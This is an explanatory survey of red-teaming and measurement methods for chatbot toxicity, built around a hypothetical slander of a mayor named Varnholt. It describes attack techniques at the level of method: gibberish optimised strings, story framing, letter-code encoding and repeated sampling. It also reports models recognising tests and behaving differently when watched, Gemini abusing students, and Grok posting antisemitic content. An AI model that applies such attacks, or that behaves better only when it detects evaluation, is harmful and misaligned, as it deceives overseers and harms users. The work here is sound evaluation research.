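An optimised string of gibberish adds almost nothing to the expected number, but it matters for deliberate misuse because an attacker decides how often to send it. Someone who wants 1,000 differently worded slanders of Varnholt for a network of fake accounts would need about ten million queries using the ordinary question, but only 1,500 using a string that works two times in three. To judge this threat, the developer needs to know how hard the string is to find and how much effort it saves an attacker who could instead write the slander by hand or use a model without safeguards.

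### Prompts that the model finds likely

An early attempt to make searches more realistic was to reward them for likely prompts. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained one language model to attack another in the middle of a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacking model adds some text to the conversation, and the tested model continues it. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the added text and $s'$ the continuation, the reward is

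$$R = \alpha\,U(s') + \zeta\,U(a, s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{len}(a)}$$

Here $U$ is the probability that a text is unsafe, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the tested model would have written $a$. The last term, which is low for gibberish, is the logarithm of the geometric mean token probability, the measure that Skapars and Manino applied to replies.

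The method drew unsafe text from Llama-3.1 8B up to about five times as often as earlier methods did, using prompts that were about twice as likely under the model. When Hardy and colleagues optimised for unsafe text alone, the prompts became less likely, so the search needed the extra term to keep them realistic.

A prompt with a high probability under the model is not necessarily one that people often send. Many people type questions like "whos ilse varnholt mayor??", which is improbable as written English. A fluent paragraph about municipal pension funds may score well even if nobody has ever sent it to a chatbot. The score is also averaged per token, so it can be high for a text that is very unlikely as a whole. *ASTPrompter* produces prompts that a gibberish filter would miss, which is useful, but it can't show what share of real queries such prompts make up.

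### From single questions to kinds of question

Another approach is to search for categories of query that draw bad replies, as Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) do in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. A category is a short description that many different queries could fit, such as a request for a numbered list of the disadvantages of Paris. If many queries in a category draw bad replies, a new user who asks something similar will probably get a bad reply too.

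The method uses one model to write categories and another to write queries that fit them. Rahn and colleagues trained both on 1.4 million queries from public collections, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had described each query by ten attributes, such as topic, tone and format. They also trained reward models to score how badly a reply breaks a given principle. A category's score is the average of these scores over 16 queries.

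They search for high-scoring categories with two algorithms:

- *Category-Level RL* uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer. It leaves the query writer alone, so the queries stay varied and natural.
- *Query-Category Iteration* keeps a small pool of the queries that have drawn the worst replies. A strong language model describes what they have in common, and this description becomes the new category. The algorithm then drops some of its attributes at random, tries queries that fit the remaining ones as well as queries from random categories, and updates the pool.

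Dropping attributes helps to isolate the cause. If the model accuses Varnholt when users ask in German for a numbered list of her failings, and still does so when they ask in English, the use of German is not the cause.

The 12 principles came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They cover sexism, racism, religious discrimination, abuse, cruelty, illegal and unethical behaviour, conspiracy theories, AI supremacy, self-preservation, and claims to have a body or a life history. The seven models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which have newer successors. With about 100,000 queries per search, both algorithms found worse categories than random sampling in every comparison. For religious discrimination by GPT-4.1 Mini, the worst category found by random sampling scored −1.71, while the worst found by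 the two algorithms scored 2.57 and 2.82. These scores have no fixed unit, so a tester cannot convert them into a rate.

Those comparisons allowed queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives such queries the lowest score, in order to find failures that would surprise an innocent user. One resulting category was requests in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku often included "aggressive migrants" in its lists. Another category was requests for funny names for women's courses, and Claude Sonnet 4 responded with jokes about nagging, moods and make-up.

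People could easily make either request, but both requests make the result more likely. The Paris queries are requests for complaints only, and asking for jokes about women invites stereotypes. Asking for funny names for men's courses would help to show whether Claude Sonnet 4 treats women worse or makes the same kind of joke about everyone.

Categories make the missing number easier to measure. A developer can't usefully count how often users send one exact sentence, but can have a classifier count how many logged queries fit a description. If $D(c)$ is the share of queries in category $c$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ their average elicitation probability, then

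$$\text{exposure rate from } c = D(c)\,\bar{p}(c)$$

A narrower category usually has a higher $\bar{p}$ and a lower $D$. Suppose a model receives a billion queries a day, 1 in 1,000 of them asks about a local politician, and an average of two in every million replies to these contain a false accusation. That makes two false accusations a day. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the queries about local politicians asks for a numbered list of a mayor's scandals, and 1 in 1,000 replies to these contains a false accusation. That makes one a day, so a thousandth of the questions about local politicians produces half of the false accusations, and the developer can start with those questions.

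Rahn and colleagues argue that failures will appear in deployment if even a small fraction of queries falls within a bad category. That is right, but somebody still has to measure the fraction. The category about Paris specifies a language, a topic, a source of complaints and a number of points, and perhaps few real queries meet all four.

### Ordinary-looking prompts with measured rates

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has worked on searching for ordinary-looking prompts that very rarely produce bad replies. In 2025 it introduced the propensity bound, the lower bound that gives a trained generator a smoother reward before its first success. *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes it as a bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a written criterion.

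A simple bound of this kind shows the idea. Let $q$ be a separate proposal model that always writes an accusation against Varnholt. The tester draws replies from $q$ and computes how probable they are under the tested model. The elicitation probability $p(x)$ then satisfies

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the two models differ only in the token that opens the accusation, to which the tested model gives a probability of 0.0001 and the proposal model gives 1. The bound then equals the true rate, one in 10,000. But if the proposal model also writes in its own style, and the tested model gives each of the next 20 tokens half the probability that the proposal model does, on average, the bound drops to about one in ten billion while the true rate stays the same. A high bound therefore proves that the behaviour occurs, but the true rate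 can be much higher than a low bound suggests.

Transluce used the bound to guide searches on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the searches found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods find situations that bring out a behaviour but do not show how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data, or building realistic simulated users.

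Transluce's next large project came closer to giving testers usable rates. In July 2026, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) published more than 175,000 conversations showing odd or harmful behaviour by six recent open-weight models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns. Each conversation has a single user prompt. The researchers found these prompts either by using access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, or by generating and testing prompts in bulk.

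A language model judged the replies using a list of yes/no questions. People reviewed what the searches had found, and the researchers revised the questions until the judge's labels matched the human ones. With an early version of the questions, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, which is the kind of mistake that a search exploits.

For each pattern, Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many new replies to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, which ranges from about 1% of the time to nearly always. These rates are high enough to matter even for unusual prompts. If only one query in ten million fits a pattern with a rate of 1%, a chatbot that receives a billion queries a day will still show the behaviour about once a day.

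Some of the prompts look innocent at first. In one, a person who has spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor asks for a good grout cleaner. A model called Inkling recommended baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then proposed sex. The prompt also mentions being on hands and knees and getting dirty, which could carry a double meaning. A plainer question about grout might draw a sexual reply far less often, and most people who need a grout cleaner would ask it that way. A tester can check this by removing the details one at a time and sampling again.

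### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations doesn't have to guess what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such conversations. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The new model sees the earlier turns, as it would in a real chat.

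Let $X$ be the new model and $Y$ the earlier one whose conversations OpenAI replays. OpenAI uses the share of $X$'s replies that show misbehaviour $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$, to forecast $r_c(X)$, the rate after release. It doesn't need to fit a curve, because the replayed queries already occur about as often as in real use. The main assumption, as in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, is that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution.

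The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' traffic and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate (abuse of protected groups) and harassment (abuse of any other person or group).

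For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had already made a model misbehave. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to the rates observed after release, then used it to forecast the new model's rate. They also tried simply forecasting that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

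### How close the forecasts came

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, meaning cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts correctly predicted 7. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not detect a change.

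For smaller changes, the advantage disappeared. The simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, while random guessing would get 7 right on average.

The forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates followed the same pattern. The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. When a rate has changed little, the previous rate is nearly right, and any bias in the simulation makes its forecast worse. Over all 20 kinds, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was better than assuming no change.

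For toxic text, the results are mixed. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by simulated deployment | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| Forecast from challenging prompts | 18.6 | 47.6 |
| Forecast if GPT-5.2's rate stayed the same | 17.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4's rate after release | 39.0 | 63.4 |

All six forecasts were too low. The simulation came closest for hate and did worst for harassment. In the six comparisons between successive models for hate and harassment, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change correctly every time, and the simulation was correct in five. Six comparisons are too few to show which method is better, but they give no reason to discard challenging prompts as a test of whether toxicity is rising.

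Raw scores on hard prompts are a poor guide to rates in real use. GPT-5.4 wrote hateful content in response to 5.7% of the challenging prompts for hate, about 146 times its rate in real use. Dividing by 146 would not give a reliable estimate for other models. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of these prompts, nearly three times as many, but its rate in real use was almost the same, at 38.0 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average across the models they studied. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools respond. If the simulation had matched the service exactly, the largest remaining error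 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A test about Varnholt could have the same problem, since a chatbot with web search might answer differently depending on which articles it finds. In experiments with coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original conversation, the code and records of past responses. A judge who saw a real run and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

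The evidence for the GPT-5.4 forecasts is a little weaker than "prediction before release" suggests. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the launch, but they improved their method afterwards and registered new ones before looking at the results. They later found and corrected errors in two of the comparison figures. After the correction, the advantage over challenging prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and they do not treat it as confirmed.

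### What replayed conversations can miss

Some real users ask for abuse, and a hateful joke written at a user's request counts towards the 39 hateful replies per 100,000. The figure is therefore not the rate at which ordinary users get hateful replies they didn't ask for. To find that rate, a developer would have to sort the flagged conversations by what the user had asked for. False alarms could also inflate the figure. If the grader wrongly flagged one clean reply in 10,000, these errors would account for about 10 of the 39.

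A polite false accusation against Varnholt might not count. It isn't abusive enough for harassment, and the category for fabricated facts covers only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. That would exclude an accusation made because the model confused her with another mayor. The developer would need to add a category for false accusations before the replay.

Replaying conversations also misses very rare behaviours, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. In the example at the start of this section, a million replayed conversations would include about ten questions like the one the tester found, and the chance that any of the ten would prompt the accusation is about one in 1,000.

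Those ten questions are still valuable because they provide an estimate of the missing quantity. With a count of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5 to 18 per million. The tester can then use importance sampling to estimate how likely these real questions are to elicit the output, and multiply that probability by the share. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions, replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards.

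People outside the company don't have its logs, so the researchers tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which volunteers talked to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. This method is useful for outside audits of common problems, but it wouldn't help with Varnholt if she took office in 2025, because nobody in WildChat would have asked about her as mayor.

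### Two incidents that users found first

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Rahn and colleagues recount that the model abruptly called the user a stain on the universe during an academic conversation about elder care. Goodfire cites the case as an example of a rare failure that users found after release. Sky TG24's *Il caso dell'Ai di Gemini che ha istigato al suicidio uno studente* (2026) reports a similar case from October 2026, in which Gemini suggested suicide to a computer science student who was preparing for an exam.

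A forced-output test in early 2024 could probably have made Gemini abuse a user, but Google would have learned little from it, because a determined tester could do the same to most chatbots. To predict this incident, a test would have had to show that the abuse could follow academic questions about elder care. A search over single prompts, like the one behind *WeirdChat*, would miss a failure that depends on the earlier turns of a conversation. Replaying real conversations keeps those turns, so it would have had a better chance of finding the failure, but only if the sample included similar conversations and the abuse was common enough to appear when the model gave one reply to each.

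One shocking reply does not show how often such replies occur, because nobody knows how many similar replies went unreported or how many similar conversations went well. Google could replay the student's conversation many times up to the last message and generate a new reply each time. Three abusive replies in 10,000 would mean an elicitation probability of about one in 3,300 for that conversation. Google could then vary the topic, wording and length to see how far the problem extends, and count the matching conversations in its logs. If none of the 10,000 replies were abusive, the cause might be extremely rare, or the replay might differ from the original in its settings or hidden instructions.

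Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a different case. In July 2025 it published antisemitic posts on X and, as Chowdhury and colleagues recall, called itself "MechaHitler". A forced-output test before July might have shown that Grok could write antisemitic text, but this would not have distinguished it from other models that testers can push into doing the same. The test also could not have predicted that Grok would suddenly start publishing such posts that month.

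Testing the model on ordinary posts might have caught the outbreak without a powerful search. Suppose a change raises the rate of antisemitic replies to such posts from one in a million to one in 100. A test of 1,000 posts would almost certainly have found none before the change, but would find about ten after it. The developer would need to run the test after every change, before release.

Grok's posts also show that counting replies can understate exposure. Gemini sent its message to one student, but thousands of people can read a single post on X. A chatbot that accuses Varnholt once a month in public posts, each seen by 50,000 people, harms her more than one that accuses her once a day in private chats. Public failures can also change the query distribution, because people who hear about them try to reproduce them.

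### The chatbot that users actually get

The tested model may be only part of the service people use. Companies add a system prompt and often a filter, a web search tool or a memory of earlier chats. Any of these can change the elicitation probability even if the model stays the same. With a system prompt to be blunt about politicians, the model might accuse Varnholt far more often, and a filter that checks for officials' names might block most of those accusations.

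Williams and colleagues found signs that rates of misbehaviour can be unstable. In their weekly tracking, the typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical difference between one model and the next. They can't tell how much of this came from changes in what people asked, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks.

A test result therefore goes out of date even if the company never replaces the model. The tester should record the system prompt, tools and filters along with the model version, and rerun at least a small set of ordinary questions whenever any part of this setup changes. Outside testers often can't see such changes, so they should date every test and repeat a few questions regularly. If the answers shift suddenly, the earlier results may no longer apply.

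### Tests that look like tests

Even when testers use the right model and settings, the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. To measure how easily a model can do this, Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Judging by their reasoning, the copies recognised tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a standard name.

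A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, 1.2% to 26.8% of cases included a statement in the reasoning that the model's conduct was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use. For replayed conversations, all three of the study's measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real use.

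If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate of toxic output will be too low. Suppose it slanders someone once in 1,000 replies when it doesn't detect a test, never does so when it detects one, and detects 99% of tests. The tester will measure one slander in 100,000 replies, a hundredth of the real rate. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that treats a test as fiction may write abuse that it would not write to a real person.

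None of the conventional tests in OpenAI's comparison was about toxicity, so the size of the effect on slander is unknown. But forced-output tests contain many clues that the model is being tested. Few real users send strings of gibberish or ask the same question about a small-town mayor in 25 wordings. An invented target may also be a clue if the model can search the web and finds no trace of Varnholt or her town.

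Removing the obvious clues helps, but a tester can't confirm that none remain. In their audits, researchers at Anthropic chose their main examples from conversations in which the model did not mention being tested. They say this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition, and that simulated deployments never perfectly copy real ones. For Varnholt, a tester could put the questions about her into replayed conversations about local news and compare the answers with those to the same questions sent alone. If the accusation appears only in the replayed conversations, the model may have recognised the lone questions as a test, but the surrounding text may also have influenced the answer.

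### Watching for it after release

Once the chatbot is in use, the developer can look for the accusation directly. OpenAI has AI systems review millions of conversations for misbehaviour. One sign they use is that the user's mood gets worse during the conversation. In such conversations, the model is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules as in others.

This signal is better for catching abuse of the user, as in the Gemini case, than slander of someone else. The pupil who reads that Varnholt robbed a children's hospital has no reason to be upset with the chatbot and may thank it for the help. To catch the accusation, the developer has to check what the replies say about her, including in conversations where the user seemed happy. If the accusation appears once a day among a billion replies, a random sample of a million has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Checking only the 10,000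 daily replies to questions like the one the tester found would catch it every day, provided the judge recognises it. The forced-output test helps even if it could not predict the rate, because it gives the developer an idea of which conversations to read.

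## Comparing models and reading a reported success rate

People outside a company cannot read its logs, so they usually judge a chatbot by published tests. Most forced-output tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of goals that the judge counts as successful. Suppose one tester reports a 63% success rate for making chatbot A slander Varnholt, and another reports 1% for chatbot B. If the testers counted successes differently, B may still slander her more often than A.

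### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates some wider quantity, and that testers often leave this quantity undefined. Similarly, a survival rate in a medical trial matters mainly for what it implies about future patients.

To define it, they use a threat model with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ determines whether a reply counts as a failure, and the judge only approximates it. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which harmful requests the result should cover and how much weight each has. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ include the tester's access, resources and information. For Varnholt, $s$ might count any reply that falsely states that a mayor committed a crime, $\mathcal{D}$ might cover requests about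 mayors of small towns, and $\mathcal{C}$ might allow ten tries per request in an ordinary chat window.

Two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the rates must mean the same thing, so that a difference between them would support the conclusion. For example, a trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack coherence, however many patients it recruited. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity.

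### One try or ten thousand

Coherence often fails because of the counting rule. Suppose each tester has 100 questions about Varnholt. Chatbot A accuses her once in 10,000 replies to each question, and chatbot B once in 100. If a question counts as a success when at least one reply accuses her, the expected success rates are:

| Tries per question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
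| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Every row correctly shows that B is worse. But the tester who reported 63% for A sent each question 10,000 times, and the one who reported 1% for B sent each question once. Each of A's replies is 100 times less likely to slander her than each of B's, but a reader who compares those two figures will think A is 63 times as dangerous.

A report can reasonably give the success rate for one try, which describes what happens to a person who asks once, or the rate for 10,000 tries, which describes what a persistent attacker can get.

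Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks using unequal numbers of replies per request. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival. Its own attack varied the decoding settings, drawing eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack got a single reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

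Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each decoding setting. On the same model, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the temperature increased. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to small, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. So most of the apparent effect of the decoding settings came from combining randomness with repetition.

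They then tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% is only a rough benchmark, because the two studies used different judges and such a high temperature can produce garbled text that a judge may mistake for success. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

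Budgets can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that rewrites the request, which succeeded for 64% of requests on Vicuna with up to 25 replies each. A method that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded for 32% with one reply each. When they allowed both methods up to five replies, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. They also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

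### Prompts, replies and settings

It can also be unclear what a success rate is a percentage of. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and four of them (1.2%) drew at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or between 0.2% and 1.2%. The percentage of harmful replies matters more to users than the percentage of prompts, because users receive individual replies.

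Most attacks also have settings, and the tester has to decide how to combine results from different settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a letter code and then makes the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best version worked for 81 of 100 requests, and the average across versions was about 16. Every request succeeded with at least one version. A tester could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 81%, about 16% or 100%.

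Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing all three figures and the full list of versions. This is good advice, though the average and the combined figure depend on the versions tested as well as the model. Adding ten versions that never work would lower the average without making the model safer. In the combined figure, each request has 36 chances to succeed, so if replies vary at random, repetition may explain some of the rise from 81% to 100%. Running the best version 36 times would show how much repetition contributes.

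### When the counting is right and the comparison is still wrong

Two tests with the same counting rule can still fail the validity requirement, most often because of the judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second model the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. Because the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, a tester who compares them has to check how often it makes each kind of error on each model.

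Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that the choice of judge could change which model looked safer. They applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies from two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, after an attack with optimised strings. One person's labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference too small to separate the models. A widely used classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, largely because it missed fake news that Llama 3 had written. OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look more dangerous, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

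Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. They found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

The requests can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the comparison of 17 attack methods had classed as forbidden political activity. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. If a set of requests for slander included "How do reporters investigate a mayor accused of theft?", a model that answered helpfully would get a worse score despite doing nothing wrong.

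Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially weak. If a model fails on 20% of requests for slander and 10% of requests for racist abuse, the slander requests may just have been easier to fulfil. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests were fair samples of what real users ask.

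### What the testers were told to look for

The instructions testers follow are also part of the conditions, and published reports often leave them out. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much these instructions affect the result. They took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They then had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to physical health, to psychological health and to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 variants.

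One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each variant, and a fixed procedure refined them against five open-weight models: three from Mistral, plus GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-5.2. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
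| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of naming a specific harm depended on the harm. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, but for physical harm on GLM-5.2, the success rate fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to about 5% with the narrower ones, possibly because naming a notorious danger triggered refusals. The main patterns also appeared when an unnamed frontier model was the attacker, and when it was the target.

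Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions affect the result nearly as much as the choice of model. In their analysis, a typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by 1.24. The effect of the kind of harm is unsurprising, since that is what the attacker asks for. Switching between the five original texts shifted the odds by a factor of 1.16, after accounting for length, examples and definitions.

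The evidence on individual features is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Whether instructions included examples or definitions depended only on which of the five original texts they came from, so other differences between those texts could explain the apparent effects of examples and definitions. Instruction length varied across just 45 texts. The analysis had no term for each text, which probably makes the effect of length look more certain than it is.

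The practical risk for Varnholt is that nobody tested for slander. If testers were told to elicit "dangerous content", with bomb-making as the example, a report of no slander is weak evidence that the model wouldn't slander her.

### A real weakness or a measure of effort

Even with a clear definition and matched conditions, people disagree about what a successful attack proves. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate collections of attack prompts. Some were unsure whether a prompt should count if it worked on one try and failed on the next.

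One view is that a forced output shows a real weakness, however rarely it occurs. If a search makes the tested model accuse Varnholt of theft, safety training has not removed the behaviour. An attacker can reuse the working prompt, or repeat an unreliable one until it succeeds. Kaur argues that one reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce an output, whereas clean results are almost no evidence that it can't. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism, because the tester is not trying to measure a rate.

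The opposing view is that a forced output mainly measures how hard the tester tried. Since 50 plain repetitions produced a success for 83% of requests, a high success rate may reflect persistence more than any special flaw. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red-teaming exercises stop once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. This objection is particularly strong for slander, because anyone can write that Varnholt is a thief without a chatbot's help.

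Much of the disagreement turns on whether the same effort would also succeed against a model that everyone considers acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search succeeds on an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable one. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}$$

If the search makes 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable models slander Varnholt, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead works on 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.06, so a success is almost no evidence of a difference. Kaur uses the same illustrative figures to show that the tester also learns little from a failed search in the second case. The tester cannot distinguish the two cases from an attack success rate alone. To estimate $q_1$, the tester has to run the search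 on a model known to have the problem, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model slanders mayors in 1% or 0.5% of replies, and finds one slander in 520 independent replies. By Kaur's formula, this result is about seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, so it is evidence for the lower rate, even though it also proves that the model can slander a mayor.

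Treating any forced output as a weakness suits a developer deciding whether to fix a fault, build a monitor or withdraw a claim that the model never defames people. It also suits a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because attackers could then search without limits and the developer could not take the model back. The sceptical view suits a school choosing between two chatbots, a developer checking whether an update helped, or Varnholt wondering how many people will read the accusation. They need rates, equal search budgets and, in Varnholt's case, a sample of ordinary questions.

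### What a report has to state

A reader can judge a reported success rate only if the tester states:

- **Target and controls:** whom the toxic text is about, and the results for a matched target, a harmless false claim and the unaltered request sent equally often.
- **Access:** whether the tester could only type messages or could also write the start of the reply, change the decoding settings or alter the model's internals.
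- **Search budget:** the attempts, samples and optimisation steps allowed, the instructions given to the attackers and all the settings tried, including those that failed.
- **Number of failures:** the count of toxic replies and the total number of replies. In nine public reports from developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both numbers.
- **Judge and its error:** the written criterion, the judge's version and cutoff, and its rates of misses and false alarms on replies from each tested model.
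- **Counting rule:** whether the rate is a share of replies or of requests, and how many tries each request had.
- **Claim:** whether the result concerns reachability, cost, elicitation probability or exposure.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for MLCommons, an industry consortium. Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.46% to 19.74% on requests for defamation and from 17.71% to 21.79% on requests for hate.

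The testers' access and budget are fairly clear. The testers could send only a single text message, and they used eleven known attacks without adapting them after a failure. They withhold the exact attacks from the public but keep the records for authorised reviewers. The percentages are clearly shares of replies, so repeated tries did not inflate them.

The controls are good but incomplete. Maple and colleagues tested the same requests without an attack as a baseline, but did not test harmless requests in the same disguises. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues say these models may have recognised the disguise and refused for that reason, or may have failed to understand the request. Testing disguised harmless requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

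The results for each kind of harm are percentages without counts, though a reader can work out the baseline. Eight models received 24 defamation requests, which makes 192 replies if each model answered each request once, and 11.46% of 192 is 22. With so few requests, a different set of 24 could have changed the rate noticeably. The requests were also not a random sample of each harm, so the figures do not show that these models resist defamation better than hate.

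The judge's errors are the most serious problem. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies about defamation, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 19.74%. The error rates therefore cannot apply to these replies, and a reader cannot use them to correct the result. The labelled replies came from only 15 requests and may have been harder to judge. The judge may also wrongly flag safe replies more often when a request is disguised, in which case false alarms account for part of the rise from 11.46% to 19.74%.

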